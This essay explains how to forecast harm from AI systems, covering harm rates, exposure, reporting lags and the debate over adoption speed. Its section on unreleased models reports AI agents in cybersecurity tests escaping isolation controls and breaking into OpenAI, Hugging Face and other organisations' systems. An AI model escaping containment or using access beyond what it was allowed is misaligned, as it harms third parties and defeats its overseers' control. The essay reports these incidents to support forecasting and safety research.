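# Forecasting harm from AI systems in use and from AI systems not yet built

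## What separates harm from AI in use from harm from AI not yet built

Forecasts of AI harm estimate how much damage AI systems will do over a given period, and to whom. Some of that damage will come from systems already in use, such as chatbots, driverless cars and the software some governments use to screen benefit claims. The rest will come from systems that nobody has built yet. For systems in use, a forecaster can look for records of how many people used them, how often something went wrong and how bad it was. Systems not yet built have no such records, so the forecaster has to start by guessing what developers will build and when.

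A single figure for AI harm in 2030 usually combines harm from systems already in use with harm from systems not yet built, so readers cannot tell how much of it would occur even if every AI developer stopped work tomorrow. Separating the parts requires some definitions, a little arithmetic and more than two categories.

### Harm, risk, exposure and harm rate

*AI Harmonics* (2025), a proposal for ranking AI harms by severity, defines AI harm as physical, psychological or other consequential damage to individuals, groups, organisations, society or the environment that results from the use or misuse of an AI system. Risk concerns harm that may happen, and the European Union's AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), safety engineers define risk in nearly the same words and reserve "hazard" for a potential source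 of harm. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) points out that ISO 31073, the international standard on risk vocabulary, defines risk more broadly and includes positive effects. A forecast of harm needs the narrower definition used by the AI Act and safety engineers.

Exposure is how much people use a system, counted in users, queries, miles or decisions. The harm rate is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure. Road-safety research measures risk in the same way. *Needs for International Benchmarking of Road Safety Management* gives the risk of injury as accidents or victims divided by exposure, which may mean vehicles, drivers or trips.

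How common a harm appears depends a good deal on the unit used to count it. In October 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reported that about 0.15% of its users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's figures to estimate that ChatGPT's default model of 2024 gave an undesirable answer in about 60% of conversations of this kind. Measured against all weekly users, the same estimate comes to roughly 9 per 10,000.

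With these terms the total is simple to write down:

Harm = the sum, over all systems, of (exposure × harm rate × severity)

Severity is the average damage per harmful event, in whatever unit the forecaster chooses, such as deaths, dollars or days of lost work. If severity is set to 1, the sum is the number of harmful events. The formula is true by definition and can't predict anything by itself, but it is useful because its factors change for different reasons. Exposure depends on adoption, the harm rate mostly on design and safeguards, and severity mostly on where people use the system.

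Nobody observes this total directly. What forecasters have is incidents, that is, recorded events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, and their number depends on one more factor:

Recorded incidents = the sum, over all systems, of (exposure × harm rate × share reported)

Mengesha and colleagues object to raw incident counts because a count can double when use doubles, when the systems get worse or when newspapers report more incidents. They searched a public monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, for cases of chatbots and self-harm in the United States, and found 8 entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

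The formula is much harder to fill in for deliberate attacks. Attackers do not disclose how often they use a model, and failed attacks mostly go unreported, so there is no good exposure figure to divide by. When Mengesha and colleagues tried their method on cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they could not tell whether the harm rate was rising or falling.

### Why two classes are too few

A system is in use if people outside its developer can already use its present version. A future system is one that nobody has built at the time of the forecast. Two kinds of case fall between these. A chatbot released last year can double its users or gain new tools without anyone training a new model. A developer can also keep a finished model in its laboratory for months before releasing it, or never release it. A forecaster therefore needs four classes, with a different kind of evidence for each.

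| Class | What it covers | What a forecaster has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Present use | Systems in use, with today's users, tools and purposes | Records of exposure and harm, where anyone keeps them |
| Wider use | The same models with more users, new tools or new purposes | Adoption trends, and tests of the models with better tools |
| Unreleased models | Models that a developer has built and not released | The developer's own tests and disclosures |
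| Future systems | Models that nobody has built | Capability trends and expert judgement |

AI systems already in use can cause harm without being advanced. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, analysed incident reports and concluded that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities, and that many cases involve single-purpose systems. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) gives the example of the Dutch tax administration, which relied on risk profiles made with AI systems. It wrongly accused families of fraud and demanded large repayments, pushing tens of thousands of families into poverty. A forecast based only on the leading models' abilities would have missed this harm.

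### Present models in wider use

More users raise exposure and may change nothing else. New tools, by contrast, can increase a model's abilities after its training ends. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, call such improvements "non-model gains" in *Position* and sort them by source.

Inference gain comes from letting a model spend more computing power on a task. With one such technique, a small open model, Qwen3-4B, performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Systems gain comes from giving a model tools or elaborate prompts, running several copies together, or fine-tuning it for a narrow job. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser, a debugger and other tools, was the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. (An agent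 is a model that carries out a task over many steps by itself.) Asset gain comes from things that only a few actors hold, such as classified data or specialised hardware. Goemans and colleagues expect further gains from diffusion, meaning effects that appear only when very many people and firms run AI at once. For example, if one model dominates, a subtle flaw in it will appear everywhere the model is used.

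In the formula, better tools raise the harm rate or the severity while the model stays the same. Diffusion is harder to account for, because it makes the harm rate depend on exposure. A forecaster who multiplies next year's users by this year's rate will then underestimate the harm, and nothing in this year's records will reveal the error.

Some of these gains are easier to forecast than others. Goemans and colleagues think inference gains are the most promising to forecast, because researchers have begun to find regular relationships between computing power used and performance. They think systems gains are less suited to extrapolation, though experiments can measure particular enhancements. For restricted assets and diffusion, they think even the present level is hard to establish.

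Goemans and colleagues raise an objection to their own argument, which is that the underlying model still limits what a system can do. Big Sleep and other well-known demonstrations ran on models at or near the frontier. If dangerous results generally require such models, wider use of older ones adds little danger, and forecasters should focus on new releases. Goemans and colleagues answer that as cheap methods make widely available models more capable, more people become able to produce a dangerous result, even if the maximum capability does not rise. They do not estimate the size of this effect, and they call for better measurement of it. Their answer seems sound for misuse, since exposure depends partly on the number of capable actors.

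The boundary between current and future systems may also shift. Most current models stop learning once training ends. A model that kept learning during use would gradually become a different system, with no release date to mark the change.

### Models built but not released

A model without outside users can still have exposure and do harm, as events in the summer of 2026 showed.

In July, during internal cybersecurity tests, models at OpenAI got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, which hosts machine-learning models and datasets. The main driver was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, though agents running a released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. OpenAI asked two independent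 research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimates that about 1,200 agents took part in unsanctioned activity between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI chose those dates, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's own account of the activity goes back to May.

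Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, then searched its own test records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which it published on 30 July 2026, disclosed that three Claude models, one of them an internal research model, had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six that ended in such access, or about 4 per 100,000. This is a rare example of a harm rate for models under test that is based on a known number of runs in which the harm could have occurred.

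That rate is not a reliable estimate of the rate after a public release. The access depended on a misconfigured test environment, and the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its generally available models. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. A release would also bring many more users and purposes, some of them hostile. The test rate could therefore be too high or too low, and we can't tell which from the disclosure.

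The share of incidents that gets reported is just as uncertain. The earliest incident dated from April, and neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by the time of its disclosure had noticed anything. If Anthropic had not gone looking, these events might well have gone unrecorded. They now count as AI incidents, and the OECD's monitor lists them under *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). *AI Harmonics* likewise defines incidents to include those arising from an AI system's development as well as its deployment.

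### The no-new-model projection

The no-new-model projection is the harm expected over a period if developers released no more models but use of existing ones kept changing. It includes harm from both present use and wider use of those models. Subtracting it from the full forecast gives the harm that new releases are expected to add.

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and causes 2 harmful events per million users a year, or 200 events in total. A year later, a new model has replaced the old one, the number of users has doubled to 200 million, and the rate has risen to 3 per million, which gives 600 events. If the old model had stayed in place, its rate of 2 per million would have given 400.

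The increase of 400 splits into three parts. Write E for exposure and r for the harm rate, with a subscript 0 for the starting value and Δ for the change:

Change in harm = (ΔE × r₀) + (E₀ × Δr) + (ΔE × Δr)

Growth in use alone, at the old rate, accounts for 100 million × 2 per million, or 200 events. The new model's higher rate alone, among the old number of users, accounts for 100 million × 1 per million, or 100 events. The remaining 100 are the extra events that the higher rate produces among the additional users, and they would not have happened without both changes.

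The new model's share of the increase is therefore 25% if the joint part is assigned to growth in use, and 50% if it is assigned to the model. More data would not show which figure is right, because they measure different things. The lower figure is what the new model would have added if use had not grown. The higher figure is the part of the increase that would have disappeared if the old model had stayed while use grew, so it matches the no-new-model projection. A forecaster who reports a share has to state which of the two it is.

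The 50% figure also assumes that the number of users would have doubled without the new model. Suppose instead that half of the new users joined because the new model was better. Without it, the chatbot would have had 150 million users and 300 harmful events, so the new model would account for 300 of the extra 400 events, or 75%. This is plausible because developers release better models partly to win users, and forecasters cannot tell from usage figures alone who would have joined anyway.

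If a new model is safer than the one it replaces, its share is negative. Mengesha and colleagues' estimates for self-harm conversations allow the same calculation with real numbers. They define exposure as the number of conversations in which users in the United States seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and a harmful event as a conversation in which the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them.

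| | Invented chatbot | Self-harm conversations, 2024 to 2025, from estimates by Mengesha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 100 to 200 million users | 4 to 12 million conversations |
| Harm rate | 2 to 3 per million | 60 to 33 per hundred |
| Harmful events | 200 to 600 | 2.4 to 4 million |
| Growth in use alone | +200 | +4.8 million |
| Change in rate alone | +100 | −1.1 million |
| Both together | +100 | −2.1 million |

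At the 2024 rate, the 12 million conversations of 2025 would have produced 7.2 million bad answers. The estimate is 4 million, so on these assumptions the newer models prevented 3.2 million bad answers, even though the total rose by 1.6 million. Someone looking only at the total would have concluded that chatbots were getting more dangerous.

These estimates are rough because Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's figures to every chatbot while OpenAI's share of users was falling. They also had no figures for models before GPT-4o and assumed a constant rate from January 2024 to July 2025, which places the whole improvement in the last five months, after OpenAI released GPT-5. Allowing for errors of up to a factor of two in harm and 1.5 in exposure, they estimated a 59% probability that the harm rate had fallen while use grew and about a 10% probability that both had risen, with the remaining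 cases too close to classify.

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic show a gap in the projection, which is based on a halt to releases. Such a halt would not affect internal testing. A forecast therefore needs a separate estimate of harm from models under test, and for now only the developers can supply the exposure figure.

### Near-term and long-term

Many writers on AI risk divide the subject into "near-term" and "long-term" issues, but this division does not always match the one between systems in use and future systems. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) adopts a common definition by the risk researcher Seth Baum, in which near-term AI is AI that already exists or is under active development with a clear path to deployment. This definition covers systems in use, unreleased models and some future systems.

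In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that people use "near-term" and "long-term" to describe four different things, each a matter of degree: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. The important distinction for forecasters is between the first two, because existing and future systems can each cause harm soon or much later.

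Harm from existing systems can last for decades. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices from present algorithms could have lasting and irreversible consequences for inequality, and how applications that need large amounts of data will affect privacy norms over time. A family driven into debt by a faulty risk profile may feel the effects long after the authority stops using the software. A forecast that stops at the end of next year leaves out most of this harm, even though the systems that cause it are already in use.

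New models, for their part, can do harm within weeks. OpenAI began the training runs that led to its research model in May and June 2026, and the attack on Hugging Face followed in July. Anyone who made a forecast in April would have had to put that model among the systems not yet built, or at best half built. Harm from future systems can thus fall well inside a one-year forecast, and at the present speed of development it probably will. (How long harm takes to follow adoption, and records to follow harm, is a separate matter.)

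### Which harms deserve attention first

In May 2023, more than 100 professors of AI, along with executives and scholars from other fields, signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Brauner and Chan report that the most common complaint the organisers heard was that the statement distracted from harm AI was already causing.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects versions of the complaint that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms, and reconstructs the argument behind them. An editorial in *Nature* said that talk of doomsday feeds a race between nations and lets a narrow group of executives dominate the debate on regulation. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted the focus to be on known problems such as misinformation, biased outputs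 and the loss of privacy. The first premise of the reconstructed argument is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, gives technology executives the lead in policy, and shifts the attention of companies and politicians to the future. The second is that if it has those effects, it distracts from the harms of today.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt the first premise because they see no evidence that fear of extinction drove investment in generative AI, which grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. The success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. They also do not accept that more investment must draw attention away from present harms, since it could pay for work on those as well.

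In an experiment, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at Zurich, showed headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some headlines warned of catastrophe, some described discrimination or misinformation, and others dealt with benefits. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that the warnings made people more afraid of catastrophe, but that they still worried more about present problems. This counts against the distraction argument for the public, but the experiment cannot show how ministers and research funders divide their limited money and time.

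The case for putting future systems first rests largely on time. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) holds that the risks of complex future systems will take longer to solve, and that today's issues may matter less in the long run. Brauner and Chan add that even two decades would be little time to set up global institutions for AI. One objection is that early work may not achieve anything. The AI researcher Andrew Ng once compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison is now weak for unreleased models, but it still has some force for systems whose design nobody can yet describe.

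People who focus on harm from AI in use and people who focus on harm from AI not yet built both tend to assume that attention to one comes at the expense of the other. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) disputes this, arguing that present problems affect how vulnerable society will be when more advanced systems arrive. Brauner and Chan find that the two kinds of harm share causes, since developers cannot yet make systems behave reliably as intended and competition pushes them to deploy anyway. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* recommends a middle range of 5 to 15 years, when effects are close enough to current research to prepare for but not yet entrenched.

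Forecasting can settle some of this disagreement because parts of it are factual, such as how fast capabilities will advance, how severe a given harm is likely to be, and whether a safeguard lowers the harm rate. Prunkl and Whittlestone count disagreement over the pace of progress among the main reasons researchers choose different priorities. Forecasts on these questions can be checked within a year or two for systems in use, but for future systems this may not be possible until after governments have had to act.

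Even a good forecast may not address the question in dispute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell answered that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI coming soon. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, the two sides really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem now.

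Some of the disagreement is moral, and forecasts can't settle it. Prunkl and Whittlestone mention the questions of whether people alive today have a stronger claim than people who will live later, and whether the worst off should come first. Suppose forecasters agreed that one AI system will almost certainly cause 600 deaths next year, and that another has one chance in a thousand of causing a million. The expected death toll is about 600 for the first system and 1,000 for the second. Two people who accept these numbers can still disagree about which system to address first. Someone who ranks dangers by expected deaths will start with the second, while someone who thinks near-certain victims have the stronger claim will start with the first.

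## How delays between adoption, harm and reporting change a projection

Multiplying a year's exposure by a harm rate gives that year's harm only if harm follows use immediately, and often it doesn't. A chatbot can give dangerous advice within seconds, but other harms take years to appear and may be reported even later. These delays matter a great deal when use is growing fast, because the harm visible today results from earlier use, when the system had far fewer users.

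### From capability to record

A harm usually reaches the statistics in six steps. Developers build a capability, they release it, people adopt it, someone comes to harm, someone recognises that AI was involved, and someone records the case. The lag between steps can range from hours to decades.

Making a system safe can take up most of the time between capability and release. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on a 2025 essay he wrote with fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan gives the example of self-driving cars, which took decades. Developers needed experience on real roads to improve the cars, and they could extend each trial only a little beyond the last without endangering people.

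The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives figures by sector for the lag between release and adoption. AI coding assistants came into wide use among software developers within one to four years of release. Medical systems that match human diagnosis in research often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and the training of doctors. At that pace, a system that reached this standard in a laboratory today would come into wide use between about 2029 and 2031, and records from before then would contain little about the harm it does in ordinary practice.

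People may also leave new abilities unused in a product they already have. "Thinking" models work through a problem at length before they answer. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered them, fewer than 1% of its users ran one on any given day, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). Use rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. A developer can therefore end a long lag between release and adoption by changing a default.

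When an AI system already has users, an update can cause harm within hours. In July 2025 the social network X released an untested update of its chatbot, Grok. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, says the chatbot called itself "MechaHitler" and produced abuse for hours before the company took it down. The harm to the Dutch families accused of fraud built up more slowly, as demands for repayment led to poverty.

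People can be slow to recognise harm even when it is serious. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the hospital-software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. A doctor who misses a case has no obvious reason to blame software that gave no alert, so somebody has to compare the alerts with patients' outcomes to find the failure. The Claude intrusions that began in April 2026 likewise went unrecognised until the summer.

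Bengio and colleagues report that AI-generated scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited. Reporting times also vary by harm, from days for some car crashes to months or longer for a deepfake whose victim has not seen it.

The steps do not always come in this order. OpenAI's research model had not been released and had no outside users when it attacked Hugging Face, so two of the usual delays did not apply.

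### Harm already set in motion

Suppose use of a system doubles every year, the harm rate stays constant, and each harm appears exactly two years after the use that caused it. If 100 people are harmed this year, those harms result from use two years ago. Use last year was twice as high, so 200 people will be harmed next year. Use this year is four times as high, so 400 will be harmed the year after.

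| Year | Use keeps doubling | Use stays at this year's level | Use ends after this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Next year | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| In two years | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| In three years | 800 | 400 | 0 |
| In four years | 1,600 | 400 | 0 |

Whether use doubles, levels off or ends makes no difference for two years, so anyone who judged a ban by its results in that time would conclude that it had failed.

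The lag also makes the harm rate look lower than it is. Dividing this year's 100 harms by this year's use gives a quarter of the true rate. If use then stays level, the apparent rate will quadruple over two years, even though the system has become no more dangerous.

In general, harm in a year is past exposure weighted by how long harm takes to appear:

H(t) = r × [w₀E(t) + w₁E(t − 1) + w₂E(t − 2) + …]

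E is exposure in each year, and r is the number of harmful events that a unit of exposure eventually causes. The weights w₀, w₁, w₂, … are the shares of those events that appear in the same year, one year later, two years later and so on, and they add up to 1. In the example above, w₂ is 1 and the other weights are 0.

Real lags vary from case to case. A simple way to allow for this is an exponential distribution, in which a pending harm is equally likely to appear in any month, however long it has already been pending. Many harms then appear soon and a few appear very late. Let the mean lag be L years and let use grow at a continuous rate k, so that exposure s years ago was today's exposure E multiplied by e^(−ks). Adding up the contributions of all past use gives today's harm:

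H = r ∫₀^∞ (1/L) e^(−s/L) × E e^(−ks) ds = rE / (1 + kL)

If use stopped growing today, harm would keep rising until it reached rE, which is 1 + kL times its present level. For use that doubles every year, k is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69, so with a mean lag L of two years, 1 + kL is about 2.4. Starting from 100 harms a year, harm would rise to about 155 a year after one year, 188 after two and 227 after five, and level off near 239.

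The fixed lag of two years gave a factor of 4, but an exponentially distributed lag with the same mean gives 2.4, because more of today's harm then comes from recent use. A forecaster therefore needs to know the distribution of lags as well as their mean. The growth rate k matters as much as the mean lag L, because the formula depends only on their product, kL. If use grows by 20% a year and the mean lag is two years, the final level is only 1.4 times today's. If use doubles yearly and the mean lag is five years, it is about 4.5 times today's.

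Delays in recording lower the count further. If harm is recorded an average of one year after it occurs, and these delays are also exponentially distributed, this year's records show only about a quarter of the harm that this year's use will eventually cause (1 ÷ (2.39 × 1.69)), even if every case is recorded in the end.

Growth also distorts estimates of the lag. Because most use is recent, quick harms are over-represented among the cases seen so far. If the true mean lag L is two years and use doubles every year, the average lag among today's cases is L / (1 + kL), or about ten months. A forecaster who took ten months for the true mean would expect harm to settle at 1.6 times its present level instead of 2.4. A forecaster who knows the growth rate can correct for this, but a simple average of past incidents will be the uncorrected figure.

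If recorded harm keeps rising after adoption stops growing, all of that rise belongs in the no-new-model projection, because existing systems cause it. If a developer releases a new model just as the delayed harms of the old one appear, the new model will look worse than it is. To separate the harms caused by each model, an investigator needs each case's date of use and model version, because the date the report was filed is not enough.

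### Reports that have not arrived yet

Nowcasting means estimating the true count for a recent period whose reports are still coming in. Epidemiologists do this for infections, and the simplest version takes one division:

30 reports so far ÷ 0.40 normally in by now = 75 expected in the end

The 40% comes from earlier periods whose reports are complete. Without the correction, the latest period nearly always looks like an improvement. If the previous period ended with 60 reports, harm appears to have halved based on the 30 received so far, but to have risen by a quarter based on the nowcast of 75.

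The estimate depends heavily on the percentage. If only 30% of reports are normally in by this point, the estimate becomes 100, and if 50% are, it becomes 60. Chance adds further error. Even if 40% is exactly right and reports arrive independently, a count of 30 is compatible with a final total of about 55 to 95.

For AI the percentage may also be out of date. A court case or a series of newspaper articles can prompt people to report old events, and a new reporting rule can shorten the delay. Reports can then come in faster while the harm stays the same. For a new kind of harm, forecasters have no completed periods from which to estimate the percentage. Nowcasting also fails when no reports have come in. Until the end of July 2026 the public had no reports of the Claude intrusions in April, so dividing the number of reports by the percentage would have given an estimate of zero.

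### What a long lag does to a forecast

A long lag makes harm over the next few years easier to forecast, because its causes have already happened. In the example with a fixed two-year lag, a forecaster can predict the next two years of harm from usage records and the harm rate, without having to predict future growth or models.

Projecting from recorded cases works only after the first cases have arrived. If a system came into use last year and its harm takes two years to appear, it has no recorded harm yet, and extending that record gives a forecast of zero. The forecaster then has to take the harm rate from somewhere else, such as tests of the model or experience with a similar product, which makes the forecast much less certain.

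The same lag makes longer forecasts harder because it delays the evidence that would correct them. Someone who misjudges the harm rate of a model released today will not find out for two years, and by then its developer has often replaced the model. GPT-5, for instance, replaced ChatGPT's 2024 default model in 2025. Harms that appear in 2026 after a two-year lag are evidence about the 2024 model, but a forecaster in 2026 needs to know about the models of 2027 and 2028. The old evidence is more useful when the models are similar, and Mengesha and colleagues' estimates for self-harm conversations suggest that a harm rate can fall by almost half from one generation to the next.

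Bengio and colleagues call the difficulty this creates for governments an "evidence dilemma". Early action may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that annual assessments will be too slow if AI systems with transformative abilities emerge in the late 2020s. They recommend following several indicators in real time, such as the length of the tasks that AI agents complete on their own. These indicators avoid the lag because they measure capability, an early step in the chain that leads to reported harm. But forecasters must then guess how capability turns into harm, and the records of actual harm that could check the guess still arrive late.

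### How fast AI spreads

The worked examples took growth in use as given, but forecasters disagree about it more than about almost anything else in the chain. Bengio and colleagues report that experts are divided on whether the gap between capability and deployment will close quickly or persist.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's transformative effects to take decades. According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, they describe a technology passing from invention to useful products, then to adoption by people and firms, and finally to changes in organisations, laws and norms. Each stage has its own speed limit. Factories needed a new layout before they gained much from electricity, and air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better models do little to speed up the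 later stages.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They had earlier reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or fare, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a child is at risk of maltreatment. Most used simple, decades-old statistical models. More complex machine learning was rare, and none used the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. They attribute much of this to safety, because nobody can test a complicated model under every condition in which it will be used, and to the regulation that follows from safety concerns.

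The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor are looking at the most cautious adopters, while the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital needed meetings, a contract and training sessions before it could install a sepsis tool, but a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It says AI is apparently the fastest-spreading technology ever.

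Later figures for the general public show a similar pattern. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet did. In the United States, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts self-reported use at 62% in May 2026. Adoption is lower among firms, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that about 18% of American firms used AI in at least one function around the end of 2025.

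Narayanan and Kapoor accept that many people have tried AI, but they argue that access and occasional use are poor measures of how much people use a technology in their work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* points out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, years faster than Instagram or Netflix. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in their guide that Instagram was of little use until a user's friends had joined, that Netflix charged a subscription, and that ChatGPT's early figures mostly count people who were curious. It apparently took ChatGPT another year to get from 100 million to 200 million.

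The comparison with earlier technologies depends on which ones a forecaster picks. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, rejects comparison with the personal computer and proposes social media, search engines and smartphones instead, all of which spread within years. It also notes that surveys of adults leave out automated queries from firms' software and probably miss the heaviest users.

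A forecast of harm should measure adoption in the same unit as the harm rate. If harm arises per query or per decision, hours of use are closer to exposure than the number of people who have ever opened a chatbot, and the case that adoption is slow is stronger than the headlines suggest. But some harms depend very little on hours of use. The AI Futures Project mentions press reports that American tariff rates may have come from a chatbot, which the government denied. If the reports were true, a single session would have affected world trade, and the harm formula would have a tiny exposure term and an enormous severity term.

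Estimates of AI use among doctors depend heavily on what a survey measures. The AI Futures Project cites a figure of 76%, while Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys almost certainly measured different things. A forecaster who multiplied a harm rate by the higher figure would predict about six times as much harm as one who used the lower figure, before either made any assumptions about future models.

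Evidence on software supports the critics, at least for a field with few rules and skilled users. *Agentic Much?* (2026) puts adoption of coding agents on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, at 22% to 29% by February 2026. These agents write and change whole parts of a program, whereas earlier assistants completed single lines or blocks. Radiology supports Narayanan and Kapoor. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. Narayanan notes that the profession is nevertheless projected to grow for decades, and that this does not seem to be because of any identified skill at which radiologists still beat AI. A forecast of job losses based on capability alone would have been badly wrong.

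The AI Futures Project thinks AI could remove the obstacles to its own spread, because AI companies face little regulation and use their own latest models at once. These companies could therefore automate their research and build far more capable systems, which could then help reduce bureaucracy elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that no improvement in a model's design can overcome the limits that institutions and law impose, though they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself. Their reply is convincing for existing systems but less so for those the AI Futures Project has in mind, because there the disagreement is over whether such limits would still hold, and past technologies offer no test of that.

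### What each view implies for future systems

A rough calculation shows how much the speed of adoption matters for the division between present and future systems. Assume that developers release models at a steady pace, that each model eventually causes the same amount of harm, and that the lag from release to harm is exponential with mean M. The share of harm t years from now that comes from models released after today is then:

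Share from future releases = 1 − e^(−t/M)

If the mean lag from release to harm is one year, models released after today will cause 95% of the harm that occurs three years from now. If the mean lag is 20 years, they will cause 14% of the harm three years from now and 39% ten years from now. All these shares will be higher if newer models do more harm than older ones.

The 20-year figure probably understates what Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies, because people adopt a habit or a product more than a particular model. A clinic that takes five years to start using a chatbot will start with the newest version. Slow adoption therefore limits total harm more reliably than it limits the share involving new models. The no-new-model projection avoids this problem. If organisations and laws are what limit AI's effects, a halt to releases would change little for years, and most of the forecast harm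 would remain. A halt would remove a large part of that harm if better models draw in users, open up new purposes and eventually speed up their own adoption.

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* and Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* differ less about the next few years than their titles suggest. In a joint statement published by Asterisk in November 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors agreed that AI would spread fairly gradually until the arrival of "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and cheaper. All five thought it would probably not arrive before 2029. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that their own view would have failed if such systems were developed and deployed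 within a decade. On the joint statement's terms, a projection to 2028 can assume gradual adoption under either view, but the result of a projection to 2035 could depend almost entirely on which view is used.

Surveys of AI researchers also imply a long wait between capability and full use. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey with median dates of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years. In a survey a year earlier, the gap was 104 years. Because the estimate changed by 35 years between the two surveys, it is poor evidence for any particular speed of adoption.

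Harm would be hard to foresee even if adoption were slow. Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody knows what AI's social effects will be in three to five years, even if only current capabilities spread. AI companions and the delusions that some users develop with flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not happened when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote. They also recall that a 2021 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, was remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society, as he has acknowledged.

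### When one user is enough

The argument for slow diffusion applies to hospitals, firms and public authorities, which have to retrain staff, satisfy regulators and answer for mistakes, but not to criminals, who have none of these obligations. If one person with a model can cause a large harm, the harm does not depend on wide adoption, and the lag from release to harm may be as short as the time that person needs to prepare. *AI is Not Normal Technology* names biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk. A biological attacker would still need materials and practical skill.

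Narayanan and Kapoor would counter misuse by defending the places where attacks arrive. They recommend email filters, safer browsers and user training against phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money), because a model that refuses to write emails would be useless for honest purposes. The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls help against attackers of ordinary ability, but doubts they would hold against AI systems far more capable than the defenders.

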